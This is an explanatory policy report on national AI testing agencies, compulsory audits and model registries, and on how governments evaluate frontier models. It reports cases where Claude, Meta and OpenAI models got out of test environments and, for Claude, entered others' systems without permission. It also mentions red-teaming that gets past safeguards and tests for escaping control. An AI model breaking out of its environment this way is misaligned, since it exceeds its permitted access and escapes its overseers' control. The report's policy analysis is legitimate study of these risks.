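# A national technical agency for AI: public evaluation, model registries and the arguments for and against

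## What is a national technical agency for AI, and what exists already?

A national technical agency for AI is a public body with its own scientists that evaluates AI models and may also register them, set standards for them or decide whether companies can release them. Governments began to build these agencies in 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public. About ten exist today. Nearly all of them evaluate and advise, and very few can order a company to do anything.

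### The terms

An AI model is the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT. It consists of a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted, using text, images and other data, until the program gives useful output. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The models that meet this definition change as more capable ones are released, so it is hard to write into law, and lawmakers tend to use a compute threshold instead. This is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

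An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The most common kind is the benchmark, "essentially a standardized test for AI" in the words of FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The article covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing center. A typical question is about how to synthesize a protein using a procedure that could yield either a useful material or a harmful one. DualChem is meant to measure uplift, which is how much help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Pre-release testing, which official documents often call pre-deployment testing, is evaluation by an outside body before the developer offers the model to the public.

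A model registry is an official list of AI models. Developers are required or allowed to file a set of facts about each model, which might include the developer's name, the release date and the amount of computation used in training. Officials can use the registry, like a register of aircraft, to see which models exist and who is responsible for them, but it doesn't show whether a given model is safe.

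A standard is a written specification of how to make, do or measure something, which many parties agree to follow. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft standard for good practice in measuring uplift. Companies will not be legally required to follow the final version.

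### Four jobs

People who call for "an AI agency" can mean very different things by it, because the phrase covers at least four jobs:

1. Measuring models, which means running evaluations and reporting the results.
2. Registering models, which means keeping the official list and pursuing developers who fail to file.
3. Writing standards, for the models themselves or for the way others test them.
4. Deciding on release, either by approving a model before it goes on sale or by ordering it off the market afterwards. The strict form is licensing, a rule that forbids release until an authority has approved it.

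Testing AI models, keeping a compulsory register of them and stopping companies from selling them require different resources and powers. A testing laboratory needs skilled people, computers and access to the model, which a developer can grant by simple agreement. A compulsory register needs a legal duty to file. Stopping a company from selling its product requires much stronger legal authority, and the official who uses it must expect to defend the decision in court.

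The American testing center, CAISI, does the first job and part of the third, and has no authority to do the fourth. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the center's newest name and lists its tasks; the older abbreviation, CAISI, is used here for both names. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It looks for backdoors and other hidden behavior in the systems of foreign adversaries, and it helps industry develop voluntary standards. It is also tasked with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. None of the listed tasks concerns permission to release a model. The executive order that President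 Trump signed on June 2, 2026 provided for government testing up to 30 days before release but left it to companies to volunteer their models, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported.

The US government did block models in 2026, but through export controls. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department imposed them on Mythos and Fable, two models from the AI company Anthropic, after a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, and the center's head reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. The center's evaluations appear to have had little effect on the outcome, though Transformer hedges this point and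 an outsider can hardly check it. CAISI had no power to stop a release itself, and nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

Government and private companies can share the work of measuring AI systems. Max Fenkell, who heads policy and government relations at Scale AI, told FedScoop that the company could build tests in any field the government cares about, but that the government must analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

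### The American center and its three names

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced an American AI safety institute on November 1, 2023, during the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) reported that it would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models. The Department of Commerce set it up through NIST, which had a century of experience in measurement but was not traditionally an enforcement agency.

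The institute's legal basis was weak from the start because Congress passed no law to create it. A NIST bulletin of February 2024, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, named Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and said that President Biden had directed the institute's creation under NIST to support duties his executive order on AI had assigned to the Commerce Department. By the autumn of 2024, the department had set up a consortium of about 280 members, signed agreements with leading AI companies on research and testing, and completed a pre-release test of one new model.

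A president can easily remake an institute that rests on a predecessor's order. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The institute survived, and on June 3 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", and the heading of the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff that CAISI would continue to operate within the agency, as industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

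The center's third name came from a change in the government's term for AI. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must now use that phrase, or "SI", in official communications. Within two weeks the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its current page repeats, almost word for word, the sentence NIST used in 2025 to describe the center's role, with "SI" in place of "AI".

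It is not fully settled who directs the center. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In early November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press account, based on two unnamed former officials, of an informal reporting line from the center to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader at the time, and the head of NIST was its acting director.

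Three years after its founding, the main American body for testing AI is still not established by statute. The House science committee approved a bill to do that in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, the executive branch can change the center's name, duties and chain of command as it likes.

### Britain and the other countries

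The British body is slightly older. The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge that summer. The group became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and at the Bletchley Park summit in November the government made it a permanent AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saying it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. UK AISI began as a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no founding statute either.

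The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer judges it more influential than its American counterpart. It feeds its work into existing regulatory regimes and works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. If Transformer is right, formal power is a poor guide to a testing body's influence. But the British arrangement depends on ministers who want to listen, and a change of government could end it as quickly as a change of president remade the American one.

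The European Union went further. The European Commission created the AI Office within its own civil service in January 2024 and exercises its powers under the AI Act through it. Since August 2, 2026, officials have been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model, fine the company and, as a last resort, order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies do not need the Office's approval before release, so this is not licensing, but they must notify the Commission when a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission must publish a list of such models. The Office therefore has some part in all four jobs, unlike the other existing bodies.

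Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Singapore gave the role that year to the Digital Trust Centre, a research center at Nanyang Technological University. Canada launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 under the federal innovation department. The institute, which shares its initials with the American center, conducts much of its research through the National Research Council and the research organization CIFAR. South Korea launched its institute the same month at a state-funded electronics laboratory, and its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute. India announced a network of universities and research institutes in January 2025 instead of a single new laboratory.

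China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes, and so far it has mainly done research and held talks with foreigners. A separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, regulates the internet. Since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, which gives it control over their release that is close to licensing.

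Several of these bodies cooperate through an international network of safety institutes. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which fairly describes what most of its members are allowed to do. NIST lists a set of shared practices and open questions on measurement among the network's products.

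### Where the idea came from

Proposals for a dedicated agency predate today's chatbots. The best-known early one is *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) by Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines before companies may sell them in the United States. Tutt argued that lawsuits and criminal prosecutions would deal badly with complex algorithms, because they come after the harm and a court may find it very hard to establish why a learning system did what it did or who should have foreseen it. He argued that an expert federal agency could act earlier. Its powers would include classifying algorithms, setting standards, requiring disclosure and, for the most dangerous products, requiring approval before sale. People now often use "an FDA for AI" to mean the approval power alone.

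Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for much less in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wanted governments to invest in their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and what effects they have. They argued that this would let officials spot dangerous capabilities early and target rules better, instead of relying on companies for information and regulating late or badly. Their plan did not include a power to veto releases.

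The idea of licensing AI reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it to a US Senate judiciary subcommittee. He called for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. He also proposed safety standards, with tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, also told the senators that an agency was needed. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, enforced by existing regulators.

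Six months later the British and American governments founded institutes that look far more like Whittlestone and Clark's proposal than Tutt's or Altman's. People have since argued about whether to stop there. Public laboratories could keep evaluating models, or governments could leave most of that work to developers and state-approved private auditors. Registration and compliance with standards could each be mandatory or voluntary. People disagree most sharply about whether any official should be able to block the release of a frontier model, and whether that official should belong to the body that tests it.

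## Why should the state test models when companies and private auditors can?

Developers already test their own models before release, and some let outsiders test them too, so supporters of a public testing agency have to say what it would add. They tend to offer several reasons together, but those reasons support different policies. Some justify public funding for evaluations, whoever runs them, while others justify hiring public scientists to run the tests.

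### What a market would undersupply

A published evaluation is close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use without using it up and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. Markets tend to produce too little of such goods. If a published test shows that a model gives dangerous advice about chemicals, every hospital, school and government can act on the finding for free. Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and would save each of a hundred customers $50,000. Together they would save $5 million, but no single customer would pay for the test, and each has a reason to wait for somebody else to do it.

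Hadfield and Clark (2026) think the shortage is real. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who had earlier urged governments to monitor AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, they write that society invests billions in more powerful AI and very little in tools to govern it, and they cite a Georgetown University estimate that 2 percent of AI research concerns safety. The estimate is weak evidence about evaluations, since it covers all safety research and nobody knows what the right share would be. Some evaluation also happens without the state. Developers publish test results partly because customers want them, and donors support METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own.

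The public-good argument is sound, but it supports paying for evaluations with public money rather than having the state run them. Governments finance much medical research in universities they don't run, and they could finance evaluations the same way. The argument also applies most directly to published results. A secret finding about weapons may still protect everybody, as national defense does, but outsiders can't use or check it.

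Developers also know far more about their models than anybody else. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this kind of gap can drive good products out of a market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls. A developer that spends heavily on safety faces the same problem if customers can't see the difference. An independent test would let the developer prove that its model is safer and charge more for it.

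This fits AI only in part. Customers find out within days whether a model writes good code, and they leave if it doesn't. But using a model won't show them whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and they have little reason to pay to find out, because the victims would mostly be other people. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Better-informed buyers wouldn't remove it, so the information has to reach someone who acts for the public.

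Governments now learn much of what they know about AI models from the companies that make them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies deserve some credit for reporting these cases, but outsiders can't tell how many others they kept quiet or failed to notice.

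A government could try to close the gap by ordering companies to disclose more, which is cheaper than a laboratory. California did this in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Two of the report's many contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Under SB 53, the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and public bodies check it. The approach is sensible for a period of great uncertainty, but public bodies need people who can do the checking, and the report concedes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

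### Self-grading, secrets and expertise

A developer that tests its own model has a financial reason to pass it, because a failed test delays release and therefore revenue. The company's testers may be scrupulous, but their employer decides how long they have and which of their results to publish.

Good evidence on this problem comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and auditors whom the plants chose and paid tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to other plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their emissions. Both groups of auditors were private,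 so the state didn't have to take the readings itself, though somebody had to check the auditors' work and the plants could no longer choose or pay them. The conflict of interest is therefore a strong reason for independent testing but a weaker one for public laboratories.

The state is better placed to run tests that depend on classified knowledge. To test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator must know which advice is correct and which steps are hard. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes much of that knowledge secret, so a private evaluator without clearance can't use it to grade a model's answers. Testing for cyber capabilities raises a similar difficulty, because intelligence agencies know of attack methods that they won't share with a company.

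This is the hardest argument for advocates of a private testing market to answer, although it applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. Much of the relevant biology has been openly published. Hadfield and Clark note that Anthropic hired a private consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, in 2023 to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. Private contractors even operate the American nuclear weapons laboratories, under federal ownership and secrecy rules. So the government has to control the secrets and the tests that use them, but it doesn't have to employ every tester. CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, so classified ones need another partner inside government.

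The last argument is that a government needs its own experts to judge other people's claims and the tests behind them. Officials will receive safety reports from developers, audits from private firms and warnings from foreign governments, and these will sometimes conflict. Officials also have to make decisions about particular models whether or not they have a testing agency, as the Commerce Department did when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Testing frontier models is a new skill that people learn mainly by doing it, so a public body that only reads other people's reports will probably get worse at judging them. That is a reason for the government to employ its own testers instead of borrowing them from universities when needed.

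### Which tests need a public body?

These arguments apply to some tests much more than others. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues at Oxford and the Hertie School in Berlin tried to sort the tests by looking at how nine other high-risk fields divide the work between public and private bodies. The cases, eight American and one from the European Union, are aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

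For each field, they asked who develops the audit (which in their paper includes model evaluations), who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated the field high, medium or low on several conditions, using a stand-in measure for each. They measured uncertainty about risk by the length of the international technical standards and the share still in draft. They measured the cost of verifying a company's claims by how invasive the inspection has to be, and the sensitivity of the information by official secrecy classifications. These three conditions and the potential harm to outsiders make up what they call criticality. They measured market concentration separately.

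Public bodies did more of the work where criticality and concentration were high. In aviation, officials help develop the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security information, and the public body oversees the auditors. On a scale from 1 to 3, the researchers' ratings averaged 2.66 overall for nuclear cybersecurity, 2.43 for aviation, and 1.43 for both accounting and radio devices.

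Advanced AI's score ranges from 1.7 to 2.86. The bottom of the range is close to the score for financial securities and the top is above the score for nuclear cybersecurity, so the method can't establish how dangerous AI is, but a government that already has a view can use it to see what kind of system usually goes with that view.

Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies should take part directly in evaluations that concern critical risks such as national security, involve sensitive information and need deep access to the model. In a black-box test, the evaluator types in questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. In a white-box test, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings, and gray-box tests fall in between. A serious test of how much a model can help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon often needs gray- or white-box access. The results could show a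 criminal how to misuse the model, and the test questions become worthless if they leak into a model's training data. Because the methods are unstandardized and expensive, a customer can't easily tell a careful private tester from a careless one. Stein and colleagues would accept either public staff or outside specialists appointed by the public body for these tests, possibly in a joint team with people from the company.

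They would leave most other work to private firms under public oversight. This includes black-box benchmarks, most audits of computer and physical security, and governance audits, which check whether a company follows proper procedures for managing risk. Auditors in other industries have long done similar work, disclosure would seldom cause harm, and competition may improve the methods. The public body would accredit the auditors and punish bad ones.

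The division is persuasive, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers describe who does what in nine fields but don't measure whether any of the systems works. They assume that a system works best when the type of auditor suits the conditions, which a skeptic would want them to show. Some of their proxies are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to gauge public concern. They estimate that the United States would need hundreds of public auditors by scaling other agencies' staff to a $25 billion AI industry, and they call this a rough first attempt. Their reasoning also doesn't rule out private and public auditors learning side by side. But they warn that firms with inside access may withhold what they learn, as oil companies did with climate research, which is a further reason for officials to run some tests themselves.

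### Private evaluators and licensed private regulators

METR and Apollo Research, a London evaluator best known for testing models for deceptive behavior, have done some of the most respected outside work on frontier models. They can hire quickly and specialize, and they helped invent the methods that public institutes now use. People also move between private evaluators and public institutes. Paul Christiano founded the research center from which METR grew and later led AI safety at the American institute.

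These groups have no legal right to examine a model. The developer decides which version they get, for how long, with how much access to its internal workings, and often what they may publish. METR noted in April 2025 that it had only a short time with OpenAI's o3 model before release. A public institute like CAISI has the same weakness, because its access also depends on voluntary agreements. The remedy is a legal duty to grant access. A legislature could extend that duty to cover private evaluators as well as public ones, though it would be reluctant to open a company's most valuable secrets to any group that asked.

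Hadfield and Clark propose a larger role for private bodies, an idea they first published in 2019. They argue that under ordinary regulation, officials can't turn general goals into technical requirements fast enough, and that industry standards let companies settle questions of public values without answering to voters. In the regulatory markets they describe, a government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several competing private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They aren't supposed to compete on how strict they are, because any regulator that misses the government's target can lose its license.

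Their worked example concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model's safeguards to find weak points. To get a license, a company must convince a government-appointed group of experts that its methods can show, with high confidence, that skilled attackers can't use the model to make terrorists better able to produce certain toxins. The experts check the licensed companies often and replace this general standard with exact measures as the science improves. Nonprofit evaluators could then raise money to expand, or become businesses, because they would have customers.

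The scheme would pull private capital into testing, and a regulator licensed in several countries could spare companies from repeating the same tests. Each country would keep its own targets, with no need to negotiate common rules. Hadfield and Clark cite medical devices as a warning, because two decades of work, begun in 1992, failed to produce harmonized rules for them. Some US federal bills now contain a related idea, called independent verification organizations.

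Even so, a market of private regulators suits frontier models badly in two ways. The first is that few companies build these models. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government that oversees five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and they admit that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI. Stein and colleagues assumed six frontier developers for their concentration measure. With six customers, five private regulators would average just over one each, and losing a single contract could ruin a strict regulator. Having so few companies makes public testing easier, because an agency would have few models to test.

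A government can also judge private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but it can't wait for biological attacks to judge private regulators of AI. The expert group in the example would have to decide whether a red-teaming company's tests were good enough, and the surest way to do that would be to run its own tests. The government would then have built much of a national technical agency to oversee the market that was meant to replace it. Hadfield and Clark accept part of this, writing that governments would still have to recruit technical experts and pay for serious oversight, and they list capture of the private regulators among the risks.

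They are more doubtful about public laboratories than the record warrants. They say that building new regulatory technology "is just not what the public sector is good at", but UK AISI built Inspect, an open-source evaluation toolkit that many outside testers have taken up. Stein and colleagues present it as an example for other institutes. Still, one good toolkit doesn't show that governments can keep pace for years. In April 2024 Hadfield's former institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, brought 33 experts together to work out how regulatory markets might operate, according to its *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* The experts identified the main obstacles and some practical steps, but a working market is still some way off.

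### Liability, insurance and sector regulators

The state could instead make developers pay for the harm their models cause and leave the testing to them. A company that expects to pay for all of that harm has a reason to run any test that costs less than the harm it prevents. Officials don't have to choose the tests, and the company can use everything it knows about its own model.

The weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Society should want a test if the expected damage it prevents is greater than its cost. The company will want the test only if it reduces the company's own expected payments by more than that cost. Suppose a $10 million test would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The test is worth $100 million to society, but only $2 million to a company that could pay at most $20 billion, so the company will skip it.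 The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". It matters most for the rare catastrophes that worry supporters of public testing, and hardly at all for everyday harms such as bad financial advice, where liability may well do better than an agency.

Compulsory insurance would help somewhat. Insurers would charge less for models that had passed good tests and would send their own inspectors. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, which were causing fires. But those fires were common enough for insurers to learn from. Insurers have no such history for AI catastrophes, and they cap what they will pay. They would need evaluation results to set a sensible price, so insurance is more likely to create demand for tests than to replace them.

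American legislators haven't relied much on private lawsuits in their new AI laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts on frontier AI expressly bar private suits for violations, and that California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. These provisions cover breaches of the acts, not ordinary negligence claims. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would go further and shield developers from liability for "critical harms" they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol. The case for relying on liability weakens as legislatures grant more protection of this kind.

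Opponents of a new agency also point to existing regulators. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that American agencies and courts can apply existing law to AI case by case, and that a general AI regulator would slow down useful products to prevent speculative harms. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical software, transport agencies oversee vehicles and aircraft, and consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to a company whatever software it uses. The libertarian Cato Institute makes a broadly similar argument. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, urges light-touch legislation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation, and expects that heavier rules would have to survive a presidential veto.

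The argument for leaving AI to sector regulators is strong for specific uses of AI. A medical regulator knows the harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and a general AI agency would have to learn it from scratch. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model that has no particular use yet. No sector regulator is clearly responsible for checking whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent, and by the time the model reaches a hospital or a bank, it has been on sale for months. Sector regulators would also benefit from shared technical help, since few can afford a team of frontier-model specialists. A testing agency with no power over products could provide that help and leave the decisions to the regulators.

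### Private auditing in practice

The United States is now trying out private auditing on the companies themselves. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which appears as xAI in some accounts and as SpaceX in others. The two-page accord, as Mascellino describes it, calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

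1. The company monitors each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that the model doesn't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

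The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

To carry it out, the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In mid-October it began work with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the industry create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). This private body would make and enforce rules for its own members, as one already does for American stockbrokers.

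On December 3 the SI Force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, which originally had none (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

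The four layers closely resemble how listed companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. The resemblance may be deliberate, since Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission. Accounting is one of the two fields that score lowest on Stein and colleagues' scale. It has relatively little potential to harm outsiders, and auditors can check the books against long-settled rules. If AI belongs near the top of the scale, the accord's design comes from the wrong industry.

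State laws have more force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a plan for handling catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. They must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to hire any. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes Illinois's SB 315 as substantially modeled on SB 53. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

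SB 315 goes beyond California's law mainly by requiring audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement, which applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act's framework requirements. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. A lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

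| | White House accord | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Law since January 2026 | Law from January 2027 |
| Outside auditor | By December 31, 2026 | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Subject of the audit | Whether the company's controls work | None | Whether the company met the framework requirements |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

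The Illinois audit is a governance audit, which Stein and colleagues would give to private firms. It should catch a company that breaks its own commitments, but probably not one that writes a weak plan and follows it. None of the three schemes requires anyone outside the company to find out what the model can do, so adversarial tests with deep access, for which the argument for a public body is strongest, remain voluntary.

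It is also uncertain who will carry out the Illinois audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, write that the act describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. Large accounting firms know how to check an organization against a written plan but haven't yet built knowledge of frontier models into their methods. Specialist AI evaluators have that knowledge, but they test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The act requires auditors to be competent and independent but creates no license, register or disciplinary board for them. Malackowski and Malackowski founded a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from a large new market for it, but their description of the gap is still convincing. The six companies that signed the accord have until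 the end of December to find auditors from the same small group.

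## How does a government test an AI model, and what have the tests found?

UK AISI and CAISI test frontier models in much the same way. They agree terms with the developer, get access to the model, give it tasks related to a particular danger, and compare its results with those of other models and human experts. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations, but only a few are public. In these tests, models' dangerous skills have grown quickly, especially in hacking, and UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has attacked. There is little evidence that government tests have stopped any releases.

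### The steps of an evaluation

Customers can use a closed model only through the company's servers, so officials need an agreement with the company to test it before release. Signing is voluntary, even under the executive order of June 2026. The agreement sets which version of the model the evaluators get and for how long, but outsiders seldom see the terms. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Evaluators can run an open-weight model themselves without an agreement, because the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

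Evaluators of a closed model usually get an API, an interface through which their software sends the model requests and receives its answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the institute tests "checkpoints", or saved versions of a model, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of carrying one out, so evaluators switch the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and leave them on to measure how hard it is for a criminal to use those abilities. Evaluators also want internal documents, such as the company's own test results and details of its training data, so that they can check the company's claims and look for dangers that its staff missed. Companies have a reason to withhold much of this, because a leak would help competitors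 and attackers.

Governments choose which risks to test for partly on political grounds. UK AISI tests models for skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, for the ability to work without supervision or escape human control, and for effects on society such as political persuasion. In the US, CAISI works on national security, and the Trump administration also told CAISI's parent agency to publish tests of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, as NIST (2026) told its advisory committee.

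The tests vary widely in how much time and labor they take. Software can put hundreds of questions to a model and grade the answers in an afternoon. Longer tasks ask the model to write something substantial, such as step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. Agent tasks give the model tools and let it work alone over many steps. In a "capture the flag" challenge, it has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text, and in a cyber range it has to work its way through a whole simulated network. Experts also try to get past the model's safeguards by hand. The most direct test of danger is an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model and another group has only the internet. An uplift study needs so many volunteers and so much time that evaluators can't repeat it for every new model.

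A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluators work to get a good one, which they call elicitation. Much of this work is building a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and divide a job into parts. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could also reach a 25 percent success rate using about 13 percent as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) as it needed with the ordinary one. A patient attacker could do the same work, or better, so a low score is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

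Human results make the models' scores easier to interpret. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on UK AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions. For cyber tasks, the institute instead records how long a skilled person needs to finish each one.

Scoring is easy when the model has to find a flag, which is a hidden piece of text, because the model either finds it or doesn't. Laboratory protocols are harder to grade. UK AISI uses other language models to mark them from 1 to 10, and a protocol that scores below 5 lacks at least one essential component. To check the marks, the institute had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. Since the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, the institute normally runs each task ten times and averages the results.

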